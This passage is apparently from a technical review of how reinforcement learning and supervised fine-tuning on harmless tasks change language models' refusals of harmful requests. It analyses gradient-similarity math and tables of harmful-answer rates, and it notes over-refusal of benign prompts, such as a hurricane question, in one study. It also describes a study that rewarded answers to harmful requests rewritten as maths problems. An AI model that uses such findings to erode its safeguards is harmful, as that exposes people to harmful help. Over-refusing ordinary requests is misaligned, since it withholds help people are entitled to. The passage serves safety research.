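The last column shows why jailbreaks may be the first place to look for damage. The same shift in score moves a probability much further when that probability starts near 50%. A test of only plain harmful requests, nearly all of which the model refuses, could miss a shift that would be clear on jailbreaks that work about half the time. The 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, which got worse mainly on jailbreaks, may be an example.

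The similarity between the prompts and the model's starting point both matter a great deal here. Before training, the model refused a benign prompt 10 per cent of the time, and training removed those refusals.

### When the model never refuses its training prompts

On ordinary maths problems, a chat model almost never refuses. To see what this does to the example, suppose the trainer uses GRPO and samples G responses to the benign prompt. A response that answers moves the score in proportion to A(1 − p), and a refusal moves it in proportion to −A·p. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so most of this cancels and leaves

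$$\Delta s(\text{benign}) = -\frac{\eta}{G} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{refusals}} A_i$$

Only the refusals in the group contribute to the sum. If seven of eight responses are right answers with a reward of 1 and the other is a refusal with a reward of 0, the refusal has an advantage of about −2.65 and the score rises by 0.33η. The score on a harmful prompt with a similarity of 0.6 rises by 0.6 times as much. If all eight responses are attempts at the problem, the score doesn't change, however many are right. Training can still teach the model to solve the problem, but it doesn't directly make the model more likely to answer rather than refuse.

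Some versions of GRPO, including the one Wang, Liu and colleagues describe, divide each response's contribution by its length. The cancellation is then imperfect, but the remainder still has a factor of 1 − p, so it is tiny when the model nearly always answers.

Refusals soon become too rare to matter in training. If a model refuses a prompt 10 per cent of the time, 57 per cent of groups of eight responses will contain at least one refusal. At a refusal rate of 0.1 per cent, only 0.8 per cent will.

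A maths set gives the trainer almost no refusals to penalise, which supports the no-gradient argument better than the absence of harmful prompts does. The absence of harmful prompts is weaker support because harmless and harmful prompts share parameters and may well have similar features. Any spillover from maths training has to come through other things the model learns, such as a different way of opening a response or a change to internal features that refusals depend on. The toy model can't represent these routes because it has one score and fixed features. In the full formula, they run through the gradient part and through tokens that maths solutions and refusals have in common.

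Training on hard problems could weaken safety refusals by discouraging similarly worded responses in which the model gives up. A response such as "I'm sorry, I can't determine the answer" earns no reward, so if other attempts in the group succeed, training makes that response less likely. Whether such responses are common enough to weaken refusals needs to be tested, and probably depends on how often the starting model gives up.

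### Harmless prompts that look harmful

The formula predicts the most spillover from borderline prompts. The model often refuses them at first, so there are refusals to penalise, and they should be more similar to harmful prompts than maths problems are. In the example above, suppose training raises the chance of answering a borderline prompt from 50 to 99 per cent, and its similarity to a harmful prompt is 0.9. The chance of answering the harmful prompt then rises from 2 to about 56 per cent. This illustrates how the two factors multiply, but it isn't a forecast, because a real network has many more ways to tell the two prompts apart.

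In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tracked the gradient similarity among 25 toxic, 25 seemingly toxic and 25 normal prompts while training a model to refuse. The similarity between toxic and seemingly toxic prompts was particularly high and stayed fairly stable throughout training. Seemingly toxic prompts were also more similar to normal prompts than normal prompts were to each other, which the researchers tentatively attribute to flaws in pretraining.

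The full kernel is too large to compute for models of this size, so the team approximated it. They used only the first token of the response, the most likely candidates for that token, and a subset of the parameters. They then reduced each matrix to a single number, its overall size. This number can't be negative, so it measures how strongly two prompts are linked, but not whether training on one makes the model more likely to answer or refuse the other.

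Lu and colleagues studied the opposite effect in supervised safety training, where learning to refuse toxic prompts led models to refuse harmless ones too. They fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 toxic prompts paired with refusals. The refusal rate for harmless prompts that seem toxic rose above 20 per cent, although the training data included no such prompts. For part of the training, the smallest model even had about a 10 per cent probability of refusing a question about how hurricanes form.

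Gradient similarity is symmetric, since K(x,x′) is K(x′,x) with its rows and columns swapped. So if teaching a model to refuse toxic prompts makes it refuse borderline ones, teaching it to answer borderline ones should make it answer some toxic ones. The two effects need not be equally large, because the error signals and current probabilities differ.

The same team also tested whether reducing the similarity would shrink the spillover. Before the safety training, they added a stage that trained the middle layers to represent toxic and seemingly toxic prompts differently. The measured gradient similarity between the two groups fell substantially. After safety training, Qwen2.5-7B complied with 71 per cent of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench, up from 34 per cent without the extra stage, while its safety score barely changed (94 against 95 per cent). This supports the idea that similarity causes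 the spillover, though the extra stage may have changed other things too. The team's theorem explaining the effect has a faulty proof, which concludes that one quantity is below another only because both are below the same average.

Adding borderline prompts with helpful answers to the safety training did little to reduce safety. The safety score rose from 72 to 77 per cent in the smallest model, stayed at 95 in Qwen2.5-7B, and fell from 93 to 91 in LLaMA-3-8B. But this training also contained 1,000 toxic prompts paired with refusals, which pushed the models towards refusing.

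The prediction seems to hold without that counterweight. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned chat models on harmless prompts that the models had tended to refuse, paired with ordinary helpful answers. In one experiment, they made four versions of the same 100 examples. The answers were identical, but the prompts differed in how often Llama-3.1-8B refused them before training. They scored the trained model's responses to harmful requests from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help).

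| Refusals of the training prompts before training | Harmfulness score after training |
|---|---|
| 6% | 1.07 |
| 18% | 1.62 |
| 49% | 1.72 |
| 88% | 2.03 |

The score was 1.01 before training and 1.00 after training on the original, ordinary version of the examples. The more refusals the training had to overturn, the more harmful the model became. Each version had only one training run, so the small gap between the middle two means little, but the overall trend is hard to attribute to chance.

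Initial refusals alone weren't enough to change how the model answered harmful requests. In another comparison, the model refused over 90 per cent of the prompts in each of two datasets before training. After training on one, it answered 69 per cent of harmful requests without a refusal phrase, compared with only 5 per cent after training on the other. Wang, Hu and colleagues think the prompts in the second dataset shared a superficial feature, so the model could learn to answer them without becoming less likely to refuse in general. In the formula, the error signals were about equally large for both datasets, but the learned change carried over to harmful prompts only with the first.

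They also compared the parameter changes with those from training on openly harmful data. Across the full matrices they examined, the similarity to the changes from one harmful dataset was 0.14 for the refusal-prone prompts and 0.11 for ordinary ones, a small difference. The gap was clearer, 0.13 against 0.04, only in the 5 per cent of entries where the two benign runs differed most. The team picked those entries because they differed, so the gap is suggestive at best. Still, an average similarity over many parameters can look reassuring even when a small part of the update causes the harm.

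All of this evidence on borderline prompts comes from supervised training, which supplies the helpful answer even if the model would never have written it. In reinforcement learning, the model has to produce the answer itself before training can reinforce it. If every answer earns 1 and every refusal earns 0, the GRPO formula above reduces to a push of η√(q(1 − q)), where q is the share of refusals in the group. The push is largest when the model refuses half the time and vanishes when it always refuses. This protects only the prompts that the model almost always refuses. Even if it refuses 88 per cent of the time, about 64 per cent of groups of eight responses would contain at least one answer to reward.

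## Why reinforcement learning disturbs untrained behaviour less than supervised training

Reinforcement learning usually changes a model's behaviour outside the training task much less than supervised training does. Several teams have compared the two by measuring "catastrophic forgetting", the loss of old skills while a model learns a new task. Few of their tests involve refusals, but refusing harmful requests is also something a model could forget.

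### Small updates from likely responses

The one-step formula explains part of the difference, because tokens that already have high probability under the model produce small updates. In RL, the model trains on its own samples, which consist mostly of such tokens. SFT uses text from a person or another model, so some of its tokens will have low probability under the model being trained.

On-policy training also has a cancellation that SFT lacks. The model samples each token as often as its own probability for it, so the error signal at any position averages to zero:

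$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\bigl[e_y - \pi_\theta\bigr] = 0$$

In reinforcement learning, if the reward doesn't depend on which token the model picks, the updates cancel out on average. In supervised fine-tuning, the average error signal is the examples' token distribution minus the model's, so it pulls the model towards every pattern in the examples, including wording and layout that don't affect whether the answer is right.

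### Forgetting and KL divergence

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, chemistry questions and tool use. They compared SFT with GRPO on each task, using a reward of 1 or 0 and no KL penalty for GRPO. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare runs with the same accuracy on the new task. As the new skill improved, scores on six older benchmarks barely changed with GRPO but fell with SFT, most sharply after maths training. The benchmarks cover common sense, truthfulness, general knowledge, instruction following and coding, but not refusals.

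The team then looked for a measurement that would predict forgetting under either method. The best was the KL divergence between the original model π₀ and the trained model π, averaged over prompts from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{new task}}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\bigr)\bigr]$$

Most of the evidence comes from an image network small enough to train hundreds of times. It learned to tell even digits from odd ones, and any digit label of the right parity counted as correct. Forgetting was measured as the loss of accuracy on pictures of clothing. A single curve relating forgetting to KL divergence fitted the SFT and RL runs together, with an R² of 0.96. Measures of weight change predicted forgetting less well, with R² values of 0.34 to 0.58. For the language models, the KL curve had an R² of 0.71.

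Two further experiments suggest that the choice of responses matters more than the algorithm. In the digit task, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which correct labels would require the smallest KL change and used them for SFT. The network forgot even less than with RL. On the chemistry questions, they separately tested GRPO's use of the model's own responses and its penalty for wrong ones. A version that only reinforced the model's own right answers did about as well as GRPO. A model trained with an offline method that penalised wrong answers from another model forgot roughly as much as one trained with SFT.

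### Why on-policy training stays close to the original

Suppose the digit network, when shown an even digit, gives each of the five even labels a probability of 18 per cent and each odd label 2 per cent. It can become perfectly accurate by raising every even label to 20 per cent. The KL divergence from the original, KL(π‖π₀), is then ln(1/0.9), or about 0.11. SFT that trains the network to label every even digit "0" also gives perfect accuracy, but the divergence is ln(1/0.18), or about 1.71, which is about 16 times as large.

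The theorem in *RL's Razor* describes RL with a reward of 0 or 1 as two alternating steps. The first keeps only the successful responses, in their current proportions, which gives the closest distribution that always succeeds. The second fits the model to that distribution. Under certain conditions, the process converges to

$$\pi^\dagger = \arg\min_{\pi \in P^* \cap \Pi} \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

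where P\* is the set of policies that always succeed and Π is the set that the model can represent. For a policy stored as a table, this is the KL-regularised optimum as β goes to 0, reached here without any penalty.

One condition is that Π has a particular geometric form, which Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge neural networks generally lack. Another is that the model fits the new distribution almost exactly in each round. Ordinary policy gradient steps don't do this, even for a tabular policy, because they favour responses that are already common. For example, a prompt might have two right responses, with probabilities of 50 and 10 per cent, and one wrong response at 40 per cent. The closest policy that always succeeds gives the right responses 83 and 17 per cent. With small gradient steps, when the model reaches 99 per cent accuracy, the common response is at about 96 per cent and the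 rare one at 3. With further training, the common response approaches 100 per cent, and the divergence from the starting policy approaches 0.69, compared with 0.51 for the closest successful policy. SFT on the rare response would end at 2.30, so in this example RL still changes the model less than SFT does, but it doesn't find the closest successful policy.

The theorem also covers only the training prompts. The link to other prompts comes from the fitted curve, and Shenfeld and colleagues say they cannot explain the mechanism behind it. *TMS* (2026) proves a limit on forgetting, but that limit uses the KL divergence on the old prompts. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) likewise argues that a KL penalty on the new task can prevent forgetting only if the new prompts are close enough to the old ones. Shenfeld and colleagues measure KL on the new task because nobody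 can list everything a model could do before training. This is less of an obstacle for refusals, because developers have collections of harmful prompts and can measure the change on those directly.

### Eight-billion-parameter models and two safety tests

*Retaining by Doing* is more relevant to refusals because it includes safety tests. Chen and colleagues trained two Llama chat models (1 and 8 billion parameters) and two Qwen chat models (1.5 and 7 billion). The training tasks were instruction following, general knowledge (the multiple-choice test MMLU) and Countdown, a number puzzle. They compared GRPO with SFT on correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and with "Self-SFT" on the starting model's own correct answers. To measure effects on untrained tasks, they tested each trained model on the other two training tasks, the MATH benchmark, and two safety datasets, WildJailbreak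 and WildGuardTest.

These are the results for the two larger models, in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

| Model and training task | SFT: gain on the task | SFT: average loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain on the task | GRPO: average loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
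| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

The paper gives no separate figures for the safety datasets, so changes in their scores can only be partly inferred from the averages. Each average covers five tasks, two of them safety tests. Llama's average loss of 3.4 points after instruction training is a total of 17 points, or 8.5 points on each safety test if they accounted for all of it. An average change near zero could also hide a loss of safety. Gains of 3.3 points on each of the other three tasks would cancel out a five-point loss on both safety tests, and training on reasoning could plausibly improve MATH scores.

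Llama with instruction training was also the exception in the team's test without the KL penalty. Removing the penalty made little difference elsewhere, so it can't be the main reason for low forgetting. This fits with *RL's Razor*, where GRPO had no KL penalty. The instruction data came from Tülu 3 and is the least certain of the three training sets to be entirely benign. We don't know whether stray harmful prompts contributed to Llama's loss, but separate safety scores for this run would be valuable.

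Chen and colleagues also replaced GRPO with REINFORCE, an older algorithm, without GRPO's comparison within groups. REINFORCE learned less but forgot little in most settings, although Llama lost an average of 7.7 points after instruction training. Self-SFT, which trains on responses sampled once from the starting model, forgot far more than GRPO. When the team generated new responses at the start of each pass through the data, SFT forgot little or nothing. They conclude that the training data needs to stay close to what the current model would write, but doesn't have to be regenerated at every step.

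### Separate modes for old and new behaviour

The result is slightly surprising because, in theory, RL should forget more than SFT. SFT minimises KL(π\*‖π), where π\* is the target policy, and this heavily penalises a model for giving very low probability to outputs the target would produce. RL with a KL penalty minimises KL(π‖π\*), which lets a model settle on one part of the target and ignore the rest.

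Chen and colleagues examine this with a model in which responses are points on a line. The target distribution has two humps, or modes, a large one for old knowledge and a small one for the new task. If the trained policy has only one mode, it has to leave the old target mode to reach the new one. By the time its overlap with the new mode has risen 90 points, its overlap with the old one has fallen 70 points under RL and 64 under SFT. If the policy starts with two modes, RL moves the small one towards the new target and leaves the large one nearly intact. SFT moves probability from the old mode to the new target, and overlap with the old mode falls 12 points.

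The two-hump policy has a separate centre and width for each hump, so it can move one without moving the other. The one-hump policy has to use the same parameters for both. In this model, on-policy training therefore protects old behaviour only when the policy can adjust the new behaviour separately. For refusals, the equivalent condition would be that the network can change how it solves maths problems without changing how it handles harmful requests, and the two sides disagree about whether it can.

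### How well KL divergence predicts forgetting

The two teams disagree about how closely forgetting follows KL divergence. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between the two across all methods and tasks for their two smallest models, so a straight line would account for only about 27 per cent of the variation in forgetting.

Part of the gap may come from pooling tasks with very different KL values. Countdown runs had divergences of up to 1,255, while no MMLU run exceeded 49. Even within a single model and task, though, the pattern is mixed. GRPO had the smallest divergence and the smallest loss in all six cases, but between the two kinds of SFT, the one with the larger divergence had the smaller loss in four of the six. KL divergence therefore separates RL from SFT well, but when two runs both have large divergences, it doesn't reliably show which has the larger loss.

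Other studies support this. In a small experiment in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), two models drifted almost equally far by another measure of distance, but one kept 95 per cent of its earlier performance and the other kept 83 per cent.

Low forgetting seems to require both on-policy data (the model's own samples) and a reward that only reweights those samples. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) tests self-distillation, where a model learns from its own responses but a "teacher" copy with extra context supplies target probabilities for each token. Self-distillation caused more forgetting than GRPO, and training sometimes collapsed. The teacher can pull the model towards habits unrelated to success, so the cancellation described earlier no longer applies.

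The learning rate is another possible explanation. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026), which also studies distillation, lowering the learning rate prevented most forgetting, while switching to on-policy responses generally didn't help. The learning rate is less likely to explain the results in *RL's Razor*, which tried a range of similar learning rates for both reinforcement learning and supervised training.

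*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) provides the closest link to safety. It fine-tuned models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with settings from mild to aggressive. Safety and helpfulness scores both fell as the KL divergence from the starting model grew. Larger models lost less, but Shenfeld and colleagues found no such advantage when they repeated their SFT experiment on chemistry with models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. A larger model may help, but these results are too mixed to rely on it.

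### How far the weights move

RL also changes the weights far less than SFT. *What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) measures the changes in released models, mainly Olmo 3, as a share of the overall size of the weights. It also measures "leverage", which is how much an update changes the model's next-token probabilities compared with a random change of the same size.

| Training stage | Size of weight change | Leverage |
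|---|---|---|
| Long stretches of pretraining | 37–38% | 0.8–0.95 |
| SFT | 15–16% | 5.4–5.7 |
| Preference tuning | 0.04–0.14% | 378–22,570 |
| RLVR from a pretrained model | 0.06–0.15% | 388–1,508 |
| RLVR after preference tuning | 0.07–0.11% | 410–665 |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) moved the weights at least a hundred times as far as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). But a typical RLVR update has hundreds of times the effect of a random change of the same size, so a tiny weight change can still matter. Preference tuning also moves the weights about as little as RLVR, even though its purpose is to change how the model responds.

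For small updates, the KL change in a model's outputs is proportional to leverage times the square of the weight change. By that formula, preference tuning changed the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model's outputs on ordinary text roughly 50 times as much as RLVR did, if random weight changes matter equally at the two starting points. Individual probabilities would have moved about seven times as much, because KL grows with the square of small changes. Preference tuning lowered the "Do Anything Now" refusal score by 18.6 points, so a proportional drop during RLVR would be under 3 points, but the score fell by 7.7. That gap could be chance, but a small change on ordinary text doesn't guarantee an equally small one on jailbreaks.

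Some researchers have also noted that RL leaves most individual weights unchanged. This is largely a rounding effect, because many trainers store weights in a 16-bit format too coarse to register very small updates. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained in 32-bit precision, performance was the same and no weights stayed unchanged. Shiromani found that 16-bit training without a more precise copy of the weights also left 36 to 99 per cent of them unchanged in SFT and preference tuning. The share of unchanged weights is therefore not evidence that RL avoids the parts of a network that produce refusals.

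Comparisons of internal activations are more informative. *RL's Razor* compared activations on random Wikipedia paragraphs and found that similarity to the original model was 0.94 after RL and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning, for models with similar accuracy on the new task. The same comparison on harmful prompts would better test whether training affects refusals.

### Longer runs and rarer behaviour

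A much longer experiment suggests that reinforcement learning can preserve existing abilities. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*, trained vision-language models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to solve jigsaw puzzles. After 27,360 steps of GRPO, with a KL penalty of 0.04, their accuracy rose from zero to 66 and 75 per cent. On older benchmarks scored in per cent, no result fell by more than about 2 points. SFT on bare answers taught the smaller model to solve 53 per cent of the puzzles in just 200 steps, but its score on a test of locating objects in images fell from 88.8 to 6.1. Some of that loss was a change in output format. The SFT runs also used ten times the learning rate, and the GRPO batches were small, so the step counts exaggerate how much more training GRPO involved.

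Zhang and colleagues explain the result through the symmetry of gradient similarity. If learning old material made certain responses more likely, then training on those responses should support the old material. RL reinforces responses the model was already fairly likely to give, so it should do little damage to that material. This argument is stronger for knowledge from pretraining than for refusals, which models mostly learn later from a much smaller set of examples. Refusal training may have contributed very little to a model's fluent maths solutions, in which case the symmetry gives no particular reason to expect training on those solutions to support refusals.

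The results may also not carry over to industrial training. The language models in these GRPO comparisons had at most 8 billion parameters, and the runs in *Retaining by Doing* made only two passes through about 10,000 to 13,000 prompts. Longer training on harder tasks could take a model much further from where it started. In the two-hump model, RL also began to cause forgetting as the new target moved further away. Shenfeld and colleagues say they didn't study RL on responses from slightly outdated versions of the model, which is common practice.

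A loss that is negligible for most skills can be serious for refusals. Few users will notice if accuracy on a maths benchmark falls two points, from 80 to 78 per cent, but a two-point rise in the harmful-answer rate, from 1 to 3 per cent, triples the number of harmful answers. To settle the question for refusals, researchers need to measure them directly before and after training, as Cho and colleagues did for both SFT and RLVR.

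## Refusal rates before and after reinforcement learning on benign tasks

The most direct test of the no-gradient argument is to measure how often a model answers the same harmful prompts before and after reinforcement learning on harmless tasks. Cho and colleagues did this for six trained models and found that the harmful-answer rate fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points after RLVR. In two comparison models that other teams had trained with SFT on reasoning problems, the rate rose by an average of 24.75 points. These averages support the no-gradient argument less strongly than they appear to, because the RLVR average combines two large falls with four small rises, and both falls come from a starting model that already answered most harmful requests.

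### Six models trained on maths or code

The six runs started from four models in the Qwen2.5 family. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B are base models, which haven't been trained to act as chat assistants. The other two are chat models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Five runs used maths problems and one, CodeR1, used programming tasks. Cho and colleagues did three runs themselves and took the other three from public releases.

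The researchers tested each model on 1,418 harmful prompts in five sets. The largest set, BeaverTails, has 1,000 prompts covering a broad range of harmful requests. The other four cover hate speech, polarising topics, physical safety and general harmful questions. The averages in the table below weight each set by its number of prompts and match the published averages to within rounding. The rates come from the HarmBench classifier, and the severity scores, which range from 0 to 4, come from the second judge.

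| Starting model | Training | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after | Change in points | Change in severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | RLVR, maths | 26.0% | 28.6% | +2.6 | −0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | RLVR, maths (GRPO) | 59.8% | 51.0% | −8.8 | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | RLVR, maths (REINFORCE++) | 59.8% | 39.4% | −20.4 | −0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, code | 14.5% | 15.2% | +0.6 | −0.21 |
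| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, maths | 14.5% | 16.9% | +2.3 | +0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR, maths | 9.8% | 13.8% | +4.0 | +0.19 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker) | 9.8% | 25.0% | +15.2 | +0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (s1.1) | 9.8% | 44.1% | +34.3 | +1.06 |

Without the two Qwen2.5-Math-7B runs, the average change after RLVR is a rise of 2.4 points. That model gave harmful answers to about 60 per cent of the prompts before training, so there were few refusals for training to remove.

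The fall of 20.4 points probably doesn't mean the model learned to refuse. If a fifth of its answers had turned into refusals with a severity near 0, average severity would have dropped by about half a point, but it dropped by only 0.09. The HarmBench classifier doesn't count vague or very short responses as harmful, so a model whose answers get vaguer will look safer. This model also seems to have got worse at maths. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, fell from 63.6 to 57.8 per cent.

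The paper's accuracy table lists Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the starting model for that run, but the rest of the paper gives Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The table row is probably misplaced, because the published average is correct only if the run started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. If the table were right, the harmful-answer rate would have risen from 14.5 to 39.4 per cent.

Only the three runs that started from chat models test whether refusals survive training, and the harmful-answer rate rose in all three. The rises in the two 7-billion-parameter models could be chance, but the rise in the 32-billion-parameter model is less likely to be. Its rate on BeaverTails went from 9.9 to 15.7 per cent, an increase nearly four times its standard error, and the severity judge also rated its answers more harmful. The whole increase came from BeaverTails, since on the other four sets combined the model gave 40 harmful answers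 before training and 39 after. This was a single training run, and another might have turned out differently.

The 32-billion-parameter model was trained with a KL penalty ten times as strong as the one Cho and colleagues used for their 7-billion-parameter models, yet its harmful-answer rate rose more. This fits the earlier point that a KL penalty on maths problems doesn't directly preserve refusals, though it doesn't show that the penalty is useless, because the models differ in size.

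### How much the models learned

Cho and colleagues trained two chat models on maths, but neither improved much. The larger model's score rose from 95.5 to 95.6 per cent on GSM8K and from 81.6 to 82.2 per cent on MATH500, while the smaller model lost a point on each. Both solved slightly more problems from AIME 2024, a harder competition, but it has only 30 problems. These runs are therefore a weak test of whether refusals survive successful training.

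The paper's main text and accuracy table list GSM8K as the training data for these models, but its table of training settings lists the MATH training set. Neither contains harmful prompts, so the runs count as benign-only either way, but the choice of dataset affects how much training took place. A model that already solves 95 per cent of GSM8K will often get every attempt at a problem right, which leaves GRPO no reward difference to learn from. The model would have had more to learn from MATH. The settings table also omits the number of training steps, and Cho and colleagues say they stopped early.

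The SFT models learned far more than the RLVR model that started from the same 32-billion-parameter chat model. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 13.3 per cent to 60.0 and 53.3 after SFT, but only to 16.7 after RLVR. So even the fairest comparison in the data, a rise of 4.0 points after RLVR against 15.2 and 34.3 after SFT, is between models that learned very different amounts. *RL's Razor* matched runs by accuracy and found less forgetting with RL, so SFT would probably still do more damage at equal accuracy, though the gap might be much smaller.

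Cho and colleagues conclude that the verifiable reward protects safety, but their experiments can't isolate its effect because the RLVR and SFT runs also differ in their data and in where the training responses came from. To isolate it, they would need to run RL with a reward that a program can't check, or SFT on the same problems.

### The significance test and the prompt template

Cho and colleagues tested only whether harm increased on average. The p-values are 1.000 for the harmful-answer rate and 0.971 for severity, which they take as support for the claim that RLVR maintains safety. In a one-sided test, p-values this high mean that the data show no sign of an average increase, but they don't show that harm stayed the same. The average harmful-answer rate fell, mainly because of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the 95 per cent interval for the change, −4.1 to −2.3 points, excludes zero.

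The interval is also narrow because it is calculated from about 8,500 pairs of responses, but these come from only six trained models and four starting points. Its width therefore tells us little about how other models would behave. A better test would set the largest acceptable rise in advance and check each chat model against it separately. With a limit of one point, for example, the 32-billion-parameter model would fail.

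Cho and colleagues also used an unusual prompt template. It left out the system message and the normal chat format, and it began the model's reply with the words "Let's think step by step." Chat models usually refuse in their first few words, so this opening probably makes refusals less likely both before and after training. The RL training used the same template, so the harmful prompts share a format with the maths problems, which could make the test more sensitive to spillover than an ordinary chat would be. The SFT models presumably learned from a different format, which is another reason to be cautious about the exact gap between the two methods.

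When Cho and colleagues removed the opening words for the 32-billion-parameter model, its severity scores changed. The main comparison of models before and after training was run only with the opening words, so it's unclear whether the rise on BeaverTails would appear in normal use.

### OLMo 3 at each stage of training

Latif and colleagues measured harmful-answer rates for twelve released versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3. Six of them come from two branches, Instruct and Think, which both went through the usual sequence of supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. Instruct models answer directly, while Think models write out their reasoning first.

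The first two columns of figures use Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge. The third uses the judge model that comes with SORRY-Bench, which scores whether a response fulfils the request.

| Version | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate | SORRY-Bench, own judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% | 14.2% |
| Instruct, after preference tuning | 5.3% | 8.9% | 24.9% |
| Instruct, after RL | 3.9% | 9.8% | 24.1% |
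| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% | 34.9% |
| Think, after preference tuning | 12.2% | 18.2% | 46.3% |
| Think, after RL | 7.6% | 15.3% | 34.6% |

Preference tuning made both branches more harmful on all three measures. RL then made the Think branch less harmful on all three but hardly changed the Instruct branch. Latif and colleagues happened to test one version twice with identical settings, and its rates differed by 0.9 points on SORRY-Bench and 0.6 on AILuminate. The Instruct branch's changes after RL, −1.4 and +0.9 points, are not much larger than those differences. The Think branch's falls of 4.6 and 2.9 points are more convincing.

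These results show no sign that RL removed refusals. Whether this supports the no-gradient argument depends on what was in the RL data. *Olmo 3* describes the Think branch's RL set as roughly 100,000 prompts covering maths, coding, instruction following and general chat. None of these is a safety category, but general chat can easily include harmful requests, and a language model judge provided part of the reward at this stage. If the judge scored refusals higher on some of those requests, RL would have directly trained the model to refuse. The Think result is good evidence about RL without a dedicated safety set, but weaker evidence about RL on only benign tasks.

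The earlier stages did include safety prompts, which made up about 4 per cent of the Think branch's SFT data (89,642 of 2.27 million examples) and about 6 per cent of its preference data (11,881 of 200,000). Harmful answers still became more common during the preference stage, possibly because of how the team built the preference pairs. For each prompt, the preferred response came from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter version. The aim was to teach better reasoning, so the larger model's response was preferred whether or not it was safer. If that is the explanation, including safety prompts doesn't protect the model unless the training also favours the safer response.

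The OLMo team's own measurements agree with these results on RL but not on preference tuning. Their average safety score for the 7-billion-parameter Think model, where higher is safer, rose from 65.8 after SFT to 67.7 after preference tuning and 70.7 after RL. The two sets of tests use different prompts and judges, so it's hard to say which is right about preference tuning.

The Tülu 3 safety averages from 2024 changed by less than 2 points during RL. Those runs predate most of the long reasoning training that developers now use, so they are mainly of historical interest.

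### Reinforcement learning straight from the base model

The OLMo team also applied RL to the base model without SFT or preference tuning first. They released five of these "RL-Zero" models, which differ in their training tasks. Latif and colleagues found that refusal rates varied very widely among them.

| RL-Zero training tasks | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate | SORRY-Bench, own judge |
|---|---|---|---|
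| None (base model) | 39.0% | 35.4% | 55.4% |
| Instruction following | 10.3% | 13.9% | 18.1% |
| Mix of tasks | 20.2% | 25.8% | 37.2% |
| Code | 25.7% | 32.8% | 47.3% |
| Maths | 35.1% | 39.2% | 44.1% |
| General chat | 55.7% | 59.3% | 89.0% |

These models were never trained to refuse, so we can't use them to test whether RL destroys learned refusals. Their results do show that the choice of harmless-looking tasks can matter a great deal. The general chat model scores highest and the instruction-following model lowest on both benchmarks and with both judges. The order in between is less reliable. On SORRY-Bench, Claude Haiku 4.5 rates the code model as clearly safer than the maths model, while the benchmark's own judge rates it as slightly worse.

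The result for general chat is the least surprising. Chat prompts usually have no single correct answer, so the reward has to measure something broader, such as helpfulness. A model that learns to give fuller answers to everything will give fuller answers to harmful requests too. Some of the chat prompts may also have been harmful, in which case the reward could have favoured compliance directly.

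The instruction-following result is harder to explain. The harmful-answer rate fell by more than 20 points on both benchmarks, even though the program that checks the constraints could have rewarded compliance with any harmful requests in the data. The model may have learned to refuse, perhaps drawing on instruction data that the OLMo team included in the later part of pretraining. Or it may have learned to satisfy the constraints with text that gives no real help. Separate refusal rates would show which happened.

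Comparisons with the base model also need some caution. Latif and colleagues gave the base model each request as plain text to continue, but used a chat format for the later versions. This change of format could explain part of the difference between the base model and the later versions, but it can't easily explain the 45-point gap between instruction following and general chat.

### A control that kept some harmful prompts

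In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, to follow a short set of written rules, including one against causing harm. They then used RL to reward it for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems and penalise it for answering the same requests in plain words. Because the RL rewarded answers to harmful requests, the experiment doesn't test benign-only RL, though it may look at first as if it does.

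The researchers tested the models on 313 new harmful requests and counted how many received an answer that a judge rated as seriously harmful. After 60 steps, the rule-trained models gave such answers to between 51 and 71 per cent of the requests in maths form, depending on the model and where its RL started. In the control, the researchers replaced the rewritten harmful requests with harmless ones, and the rate rose only to about 8 per cent, which was gpt-oss-20b's rate before any of this training. The rate for plain harmful requests stayed low.

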